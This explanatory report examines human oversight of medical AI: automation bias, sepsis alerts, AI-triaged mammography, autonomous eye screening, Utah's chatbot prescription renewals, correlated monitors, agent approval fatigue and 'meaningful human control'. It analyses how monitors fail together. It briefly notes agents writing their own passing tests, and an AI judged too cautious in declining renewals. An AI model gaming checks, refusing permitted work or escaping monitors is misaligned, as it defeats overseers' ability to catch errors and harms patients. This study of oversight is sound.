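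This helps doctors decide where to focus their effort. But other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models had learned the same mistaken association, the light would be green despite the error, and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

Reviews of the wider literature also find mixed effects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that in 11 of 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. Relevant explanations and signals of the AI's confidence contributed to this. Three of the 11 nevertheless reported some over-reliance or related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. So only some kinds of explanation help doctors reject the AI's errors, and persuasive reasoning alone has not been shown to do so.

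### Ignoring right advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases using conventional reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it missed most of the accuracy it could have added.

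The trial did not measure why, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might prompt physicians better or give more convincing explanations. But a more capable model would not help much if physicians kept rejecting suggestions they disagreed with.

An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues suggests a more specific cause. They found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because of two errors in how the radiologists combined the predictions with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement adds little evidence, but a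 radiologist who counts it as a second opinion will become too confident. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The fact-checking experiment had a similar result, although the radiologists were experts at their task.

Both kinds of mistake appear in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Clinicians diagnosed ear images on their own and then saw the AI's diagnosis, which disagreed with their first answer in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

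| Response to the AI's disagreement | Assessments | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 395 | 95.9% |
| Rejected it | 104 | 31.7% |

More experienced clinicians were more selective about accepting the AI's diagnosis. When they disagreed with it, professors accepted it in 66% of cases and residents in 80% to 84%. Junior residents who rejected it reached the right diagnosis in only 8 of 48 cases, compared with 11 of 26 for professors.

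Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer, but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so automation bias can account for at most 13. This AI was accurate enough that rejecting its advice caused more errors than following it.

The same clinicians can be both too trusting and too sceptical of decision support. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow a sham AI when it was wrong, and also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They could not tell when the AI was right. A hospital that only urged its staff to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

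### Why most alerts are false

The systems described so far help with a question the doctor is already considering. An alert interrupts the doctor with a new one, and when the danger is rare, most alerts are likely to be false even if the system is fairly accurate.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did so, using 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and gave no alert for 83% of the patients without it (its specificity).

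These figures and the 12% share of true alerts imply that about 65 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flags about 21 of the 65 and misses 44. It also flags 17% of the 935 other patients, which is 159 false alerts, so staff receive about 180 alerts in total.

In general, if *p* is the base rate (the share of patients who have the condition), *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the share of alerts that are true is

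*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

When *p* is small, healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false alerts than true ones. The table compares the sepsis model with a hypothetical one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Patients with the condition | True alerts, sepsis model | True alerts, better model |
|---|---|---|
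| 200 in 1,000 | 33% | 69% |
| 65 in 1,000 | 12% | 38% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

The better model would detect almost three times as many sepsis cases, but at the actual rate of sepsis, more than 60% of its alerts would still be false.

Clinicians who receive such alerts all day develop alert fatigue. They learn that an alert is usually false, so they spend less time on each one and may come to dismiss them without reading. The interruptions also take attention that they need for their patients. Some of this response is reasonable, as in Dell'Acqua's model. But true alerts look the same as false ones, so clinicians who habitually dismiss them will be right eight times out of nine but will also dismiss patients who have sepsis. Because true alerts are rare, the prevalence effect may make clinicians miss even more of them.

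Dismissing an alert is therefore often the right decision, and the override rate is a poor measure of whether clinicians are catching errors. Suppose staff override 159 of the 180 sepsis alerts, or 88%. The rate would be the same whether they dismissed the 159 false alerts and treated all 21 patients with sepsis, or acted on 21 false alerts and dismissed every true one.

Drug alerts complicate the count further because an accurate warning may not be useful. Software might warn that two drugs interact when the patient has taken both safely for years and the doctor already monitors the risk. The doctor is right to override that alert, even though the interaction is real. A reviewer has to check the patient's records to decide whether an override was justified. Sánchez proposes that researchers evaluate override rates as a safety indicator, which seems sensible only if hospitals also review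 a sample of cases.

Clinicians also sometimes follow false alerts, so the same kind of software can lead to too much compliance as well as too little. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software increased the overall number of prescribing errors.

Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts, but the sepsis model already misses two-thirds of cases and would then miss more. Hospitals could instead run it only on patients already at higher risk. If one in five of these patients had sepsis, a third of the alerts would be correct, provided the model worked as well for them as for everyone else. The remaining patients would have no warning system, so this approach makes sense only if few cases occur among them.

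### Evidence from real patients

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Participants know they are being tested, which may make them more careful, but their mistakes harm no patients. Simulations also tend to include more errors than real practice, because an experiment with realistic error rates would need a very large number of cases.

There is some direct evidence of automation bias in patient care. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the false reading led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that steady the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians evidently rejected most of the false readings, but accepting a quarter is a lot when the drugs can cause serious bleeding.

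*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from two Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot, which asked about symptoms and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4 when patients had used the chatbot on their own.

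Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias by comparing the specialists' notes. A program used to classify the notes could not reliably distinguish those on patients who had used the chatbot from those on patients who had not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

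The evidence is weaker than that, because the test compares whole groups of notes and not the doctors' reactions to wrong advice. It can't detect copying where the specialist would have reached the chatbot's diagnosis anyway. This seems to have been true most of the time, as specialists' diagnoses matched the chatbot's in more than nine cases out of ten, excluding missing notes. If the chatbot was wrong in 5% of reports and specialists copied half of its errors, only 2.5% of the notes would change, which a classifier would probably miss. The trial makes it unlikely that the chatbot changed specialists' decisions on a large scale, but they may still have followed some of its errors.

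A Swedish trial of breast screening, whose three reports Sánchez summarises, gives the best evidence on overall results. The investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The false-positive rate was the same in both groups in an interim analysis.

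The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are cancers that a radiologist missed. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did, interval cancers should have been more common with AI support. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The true ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18, so a small increase remains possible. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because of the AI, but the ones they found with its help appear to have outweighed them.

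Sánchez also describes a trial in four stroke centres, where software that detected blocked arteries and messaged the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. In both trials, the AI flagged something specific that a clinician could check. But the trials that measured improvements in care were not designed to test whether clinicians caught the AI's errors, and they tracked intermediate outcomes. The breast-screening trial did not measure deaths, and the stroke trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

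### Which parts of control the studies measure

The Swedish trial, the stroke trial and the trial by Goh and colleagues measured results, the first part of control. The experiments with planted or known AI errors measured whether doctors catch a system's mistakes. Cusacovich and colleagues measured both and found better results alongside a possible increase in shared errors. Tao and colleagues found that consultations were shorter, which is a result, but tested only indirectly whether doctors catch errors.

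*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found that researchers measured clinicians' performance much more often than whether clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations. Only five studies measured performance, decisions and attitudes together. A trial that reports only better diagnoses doesn't show whether doctors used the AI wisely or followed an accurate AI blindly, and these two groups would behave very differently if the AI got worse.

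None of these experiments tests whether doctors could take over after long use of a system, or whether a hospital could withdraw it. An individual doctor can ignore an alert, but only the hospital can remove the software, and to do that it needs to know that the software performs badly. Staff using the sepsis model saw one alert at a time and could not see that it was missing two-thirds of cases. They could override any alert, but doing so could not show the hospital that it should reconsider using the model at all.

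Researchers in Seoul asked 30 readers to look for lung cancer on 120 chest X-rays, first alone and then with either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy AI. ecancer's *High accuracy AI improves lung cancer detection* reports that the readers did not know there were two AIs, and that the high-accuracy one improved their detection. Readers changed their judgements in 67% of cases with the high-accuracy AI and 59% with the low-accuracy one, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*. They therefore seem to have responded to the quality of the advice without being told that it varied.

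This supports the view that better systems give better results, but it is a poor test of whether people catch fewer errors as systems improve. The readers did not know how accurate their AI was and used it for only one session, so they had little chance to grow complacent. In a proper test, doctors would use systems of different accuracy for several months, then all be shown the same few errors.

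## When no person checks each case

A doctor who dismisses an alert controls one decision about one patient. Some medical systems now decide cases that no doctor sees, or decide how many doctors will review each case. People can still control these systems by setting the threshold for which cases the machine handles alone and by auditing the results. This lets them influence how often errors happen, but auditing past cases can't catch a mistake as it happens. How much control people have depends on who sets the threshold, who does the auditing and who can stop the system.

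### Breast screening with one reader or two

In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, the investigators let software decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram in the AI group. A program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also had the AI's help in detecting cancers. A radiologist therefore read every mammogram, but because of the software's scores, most women's mammograms had only one reader.

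Standard practice takes two readings per woman. The 44% cut in reading work leaves an average of about 1.12, which suggests that roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) provides the main results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

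| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The confidence interval extends to a rise of 18%, so the AI narrowly passed.

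The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. These rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers were probably not about to cause symptoms. The next screening round might have found them, or they might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosed cancers raise sensitivity just as useful detections do. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the next screening round would be a better test. If the AI only brings detection forward, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

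The investigators chose the rule that a mammogram with a score of 10 gets a second reader, but the company that makes Transpara determines which mammograms get a 10. In the study of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A programme that installed the update and kept its rule would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads. This update was an improvement, but a worse one could also alter who gets a second reader without anyone changing the rule.

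An audit also takes time. Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants, which compared detection, false positives and the share of women called back for more tests (2.2% with AI and 2.0% without). A programme can measure these soon after screening, but it needs about two years to count the interval cancers, and by then it may be using different software.

A screening programme can stop delegating to AI by returning to two readers for everyone, provided it still has the radiologists. Gommers told AJMC (2026) that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks. A programme that had reassigned them would need almost 80% more readings to go back. That could be difficult in Germany, where *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a shortage of radiologists.

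### Eye screening without a doctor

Screening for diabetic eye disease goes further, because no clinician has to interpret the images. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that reads photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic. If it detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, the patient comes back for another screening in 12 months.

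In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested an autonomous diagnostic program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images. The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% they had set in advance.

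Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. The program refers 87 of them to a specialist, along with 84 healthy patients, and sends the other 13 sick patients home for a year. The specialist examines everyone referred and so finds the 84 false alarms, but nobody examines the 13. A clinic that looked only at its referrals would conclude that the program was too cautious and would never learn about the sick patients the program missed.

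The manufacturer chose the threshold and the FDA accepted it; the clinic only receives the result. The clinic can audit the program by sending a random sample of patients with negative results to a specialist, or it can stop using the program. The FDA can take it off the market. The patient can ask for an ordinary eye examination, but has little reason to do so after a reassuring result.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

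In early 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

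The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) would withdraw human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

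Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have questioned some of the others. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined.

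The results came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes the 91% figure look better, but agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was safe. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence that patients benefit.

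Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. For a second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short if the two pilots measure agreement in the same way. If physicians often disagree with each other, a system could probably reach 98% only by sending them every doubtful case. That may be safest, but it reduces the savings.

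If physicians found no dangerous renewals in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in 1,250 cases, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or about one patient in 400.

The reviews in phase three measure the error rate better than they protect individual patients. If the AI makes ten dangerous errors in a month and physicians review a random 5% of renewals, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. With a 10% sample, the chance is 65%. Even when they find an error, the renewal will already have gone to the pharmacy, so the review mostly helps later patients.

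Doctronic can adjust its AI within limits that Utah sets. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the state must approve in writing any changes to the company's proposal. The state has also changed the rules itself, removing one drug from the list and strengthening the requirements on access to health records, an issue that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had examined in May.

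The dispute over stopping the pilot shows who has the authority to end it. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every case (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The board only advises the department. The state or the company can end the agreement at any time, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). A patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer a renewal to one.

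Doctronic argues that physicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions might be a more thorough reassessment than many patients get now, even if they fall short of what the board thinks patients should get. The state could find out by comparing patients in the pilot with similar patients who renew in the usual way. An early answer would be useful because the experiment is growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four pilots by October, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

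### What a weaker checker adds

All these arrangements depend on a physician's review improving on the machine's decision, which becomes less certain when the machine is much better at the task. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis.

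| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Suppose one of these physicians checks the AI's diagnoses in 100 of the hard cases, and the AI is wrong in 17. If the physician rejects half of the wrong diagnoses and then finds the right one 36% of the time, about three patients benefit. That may be optimistic, since the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for physicians too. If the physician also replaces four of the AI's 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, the review does more harm than good. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment rejected the advice of an almost perfect AI far more often than four times in 83.

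A checker doesn't always need to know the right answer, though. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can order another test before starting a dangerous treatment, and a pharmacist can spot a tenfold overdose without being able to diagnose the patient. A physician may also know something the AI was never told, such as that the patient cannot swallow tablets. Microsoft's study compared physicians with the AI but didn't have them supervise it, so it doesn't measure these contributions.

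*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a related distinction between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are not. A mathematical proof may be hard to find, but a computer can check a suitably written one step by step, so a weaker checker can supervise a stronger system on such tasks. Diagnosis includes both kinds of task, because a biopsy may settle one case while another stays uncertain for months. It therefore makes sense to use physicians where they can check a specific fact or prevent something irreversible, and to be more sceptical of a rule that lets them replace any diagnosis they disagree with.

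### When another machine does the checking

If people are too slow or too weak to check every case, a second machine can do it. Doctronic's agreement provides for a language model that evaluates every patient interaction, in addition to the physicians' reviews. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) describes the same arrangement in road traffic, where intersection software grants or refuses passage to self-driving cars, and in the surveillance of automated trading.

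Two monitors will miss fewer errors than one, but how many fewer depends on whether they miss the same ones. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that each monitor misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the result for independent monitors, and the second adds the effect of any tendency for the monitors to fail together. If each monitor misses 10% of errors, the formula gives these results.

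| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

When two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many errors escape both as when the monitors are independent. Adding a mediocre monitor that fails differently can therefore be better than adding a good one that fails in the same way. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of errors. If the second misses only 5%, but with a correlation of 0.5, then 3.8% of errors get past both. Only 3% get past both if the second monitor is independent, even if it misses 30% on its own. This is another reason a weaker human checker may be useful, as long as the human makes different mistakes.

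Similar systems share errors for several reasons. They may have learned from the same data, including the same mislabelled examples, or been built on the same underlying model. They may also rely on the same input, as when a patient and an insulin algorithm both depend on one glucose sensor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, two monitors may become less independent as each improves.

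Some errors are also hard to see. Suppose one error in ten is hard, and each monitor misses 73% of those but only 3% of the rest. Each monitor still misses 10% overall. Even if the two monitors work independently on any given error, both will miss 5.4% of all errors, about the same as if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Buying the second monitor from a different company wouldn't solve this.

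Designers can at least avoid creating extra correlation. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a case with a high enough AI score went to a discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore couldn't draw the radiologists' attention away from a cancer it had missed. But this arrangement saves no radiologist time, whereas MASAI's saved a lot.

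### Who watches the monitor

Correlated monitors are also hard to evaluate, because checking one against the other overstates how many errors each catches. If two monitors each catch 900 of 1,000 errors, with a correlation of 0.5, they catch 855 of the same errors. Each therefore catches 95% of the errors the other finds, but only 90% of all errors. An analyst who assumed the monitors were independent would estimate from these results that about two errors had escaped both, when 55 had.

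If a third monitor is added to watch the other two, somebody has to check the third. The checks must ultimately rely on evidence that doesn't come from the monitors, such as patient outcomes, errors that people planted, or a random sample of cases that people review in full. The sample must include cases that every monitor passed, because an auditor who looks only at alerts will find false alarms but no missed errors, like the eye clinic that looks only at its referrals.

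Better monitoring means this sample has to include more cases. If a system makes an error in 1% of cases and its monitors miss 5.5% of those errors, about one case in 1,800 contains an undetected error. Auditors would have to review several thousand cases to get even a rough estimate of that rate, and people are bad at noticing such rare events. Patient outcomes are easier to collect, but they may arrive late or have other causes.

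Who runs the monitor also matters. Doctronic operates both the AI that renews prescriptions and the AI that judges its conversations. The state receives monthly reports, which must include randomly chosen excerpts. The state's independent evaluation could also reveal errors that the two AIs share. A regulator that relied only on the company's monitor could still cancel the pilot but would have little idea when to.

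### Supervising AI agents

A person who supervises an agent rarely faces a single decision like a renewal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person also has to foresee the consequences of each step while using the agent for their own work. Agents often ask for permission, and people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. This "approval fatigue" resembles alert fatigue in hospitals, except that a tired doctor dismisses the alert and carries on as before, while a tired user clicks "approve" and the agent acts.

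Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of "span of control" from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. One person may be able to supervise very few AI agents. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to understand each one, the person can review only 120 an hour and can't keep up with even one agent. With ten agents, the person could review 6% of their actions.

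The person therefore needs rules about which actions to review. Tomašev and colleagues suggest stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, than on drafting that email. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. The person again has to set a threshold, as a screening programme does, but this one is harder to define because an agent might do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, whereas a mammogram gets a score from 1 to 10.

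People also look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are sensible when they work. But if the agent misunderstood the request and then wrote both the plan and the tests, the two checks can fail together, so the second adds almost nothing to the first.

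Misunderstandings can also build up when agents delegate to other agents. If each handover preserves what the person wanted 98% of the time, ten handovers in a row preserve it only 82% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous instruction instead of passing it on. That would catch some misunderstandings, but it would more often interrupt the person who has to answer.

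The supervisor's job is also becoming harder for reasons that better working habits can't fix. The UK AI Security Institute found that the most capable models are increasingly difficult to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

Poor supervision can also affect future systems. Developers use people's responses to train models, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of weak oversight. If tired users approve bad actions, their approvals may train the next model to treat those actions as good. That model would make the same mistakes more often, and a monitor trained on the same approvals would be more likely to pass them. Developers could reduce this risk by training only on approvals that a second, rested person had independently reviewed, though this would use up some of the labour the agents save.

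## Meaningful human control

A tired user who approves everything an agent proposes is formally in control of it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a phrase that would exclude this sort of control, and "meaningful human control" caught on. The phrase has since spread to medicine and AI policy in general, though people still disagree about what makes control meaningful.

### From weapons to medicine

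In March 2013 a British defence minister promised that weapons systems would always operate under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argued that this promise was ambiguous because even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets some of its mission parameters. The Ministry of Defence had also written in 2011 that a drone could legally fire based on its own sensors, provided its software properly assessed the laws of war.

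Article 36 therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". At a minimum, the operator needs adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, and must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. One attack can include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

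"Meaningful human control" was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, attribute the phrase's success partly to its simplicity, since governments and the public can understand it without technical knowledge. But the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noticed that people were leaving "over individual attacks" out of the phrase, which made it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

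This problem carried over into medicine. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) found in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* that writers had applied the phrase to health since 2016. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists other uses in self-driving cars, smart homes and content moderation. A hospital has no obvious equivalent of an individual attack. People could ask for control over each dose of a drug, the pump that delivers it or the hospital's choice of pumps, and these are very different demands.

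### Tracking and tracing

The most influential definition comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and know they ought to help, but be unable to go outside, because their decision-making fails to respond to a reason they recognise. A brainwashed person fails the second condition, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and machines together. They treat control as a capacity, as Santoni de Sio did in earlier work with Di Nucci, so nobody has to be steering at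 the time.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This depends on what the system would do if things were different, as well as on what it has done so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so very accurately, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. To track wolves, the program would have to meet two conditions across a wide range of settings:

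- If the picture showed a wolf, the program would answer "wolf".
- If the picture did not show a wolf, the program would not answer "wolf".

A system that identifies wolves by the snow behind them fails the second condition when it is shown a husky in the snow. Good test results don't prove that a system tracks the right thing, because the tests may leave out the cases that would expose the mistake. No system responds perfectly, so someone also has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

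The relevant reasons can belong to designers or legislators as well as the operator, and they can even be bad. If a commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants. They consider such control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

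Moral theories also disagree about whose reasons to follow. *Reasons for meaningful human control* argues that tracking requires agent-relative reasons if it is to help establish who is responsible. Agent-relative reasons, such as a doctor's special duty to their own patients, apply to a particular person. Many consequentialists would have to reject this version of tracking because they accept only agent-neutral reasons, such as the total number of lives saved, which apply equally to everyone.

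The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The name comes from tracing a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the earlier decision to drink. Tracing fails if the understanding is split between people. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. This can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

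### Three hospital examples

A system can satisfy tracking but fail tracing. In one invented case, software adjusts a patient's dose of a blood thinner. It lowers the dose if the kidneys weaken, stops the drug before an operation and follows the doctor's instructions about how much risk of bleeding to accept. It would do this for any patient the hospital is likely to treat, so it satisfies tracking. Its engineers understand how it works but consider patients the hospital's responsibility. The doctors accept responsibility for their patients but don't know what the software takes into account. The software fails tracing because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for the patients. Patients are fine for now, but if the laboratory changes its blood test and the software misreads the new results, the engineers are unlikely to notice because they don't monitor patients, and the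 doctors because they don't know what to check.

A hospital might use a program that ranks chest X-rays so that radiologists read the likely cases of pneumonia first. Staff use a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the program has learned to rank any image from that machine highly. The same lungs would get a different rank on a different machine, so the program fails the tracking condition. But the head of radiology knows about this flaw, realises that a patient who walks in with pneumonia may wait too long, and accepts the blame if that happens, so the program meets the tracing condition. Using it may even be sensible if the alternative is to read the images in order of arrival.

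Having a person approve each decision may not fix either problem. Suppose software proposes doses of a painkiller and a nurse must approve them. A patient says the last dose caused confusion, but the nurse has nowhere to enter this, and the proposed dose stays the same. The nurse doesn't know how the software chose the dose and assumes the pharmacy has checked it. The pharmacy assumes the nurse would stop a bad dose. This arrangement fails both conditions even though a person approves every dose. A pharmacist who understands a pump, sets its limits and takes responsibility for them could satisfy both without approving individual doses.

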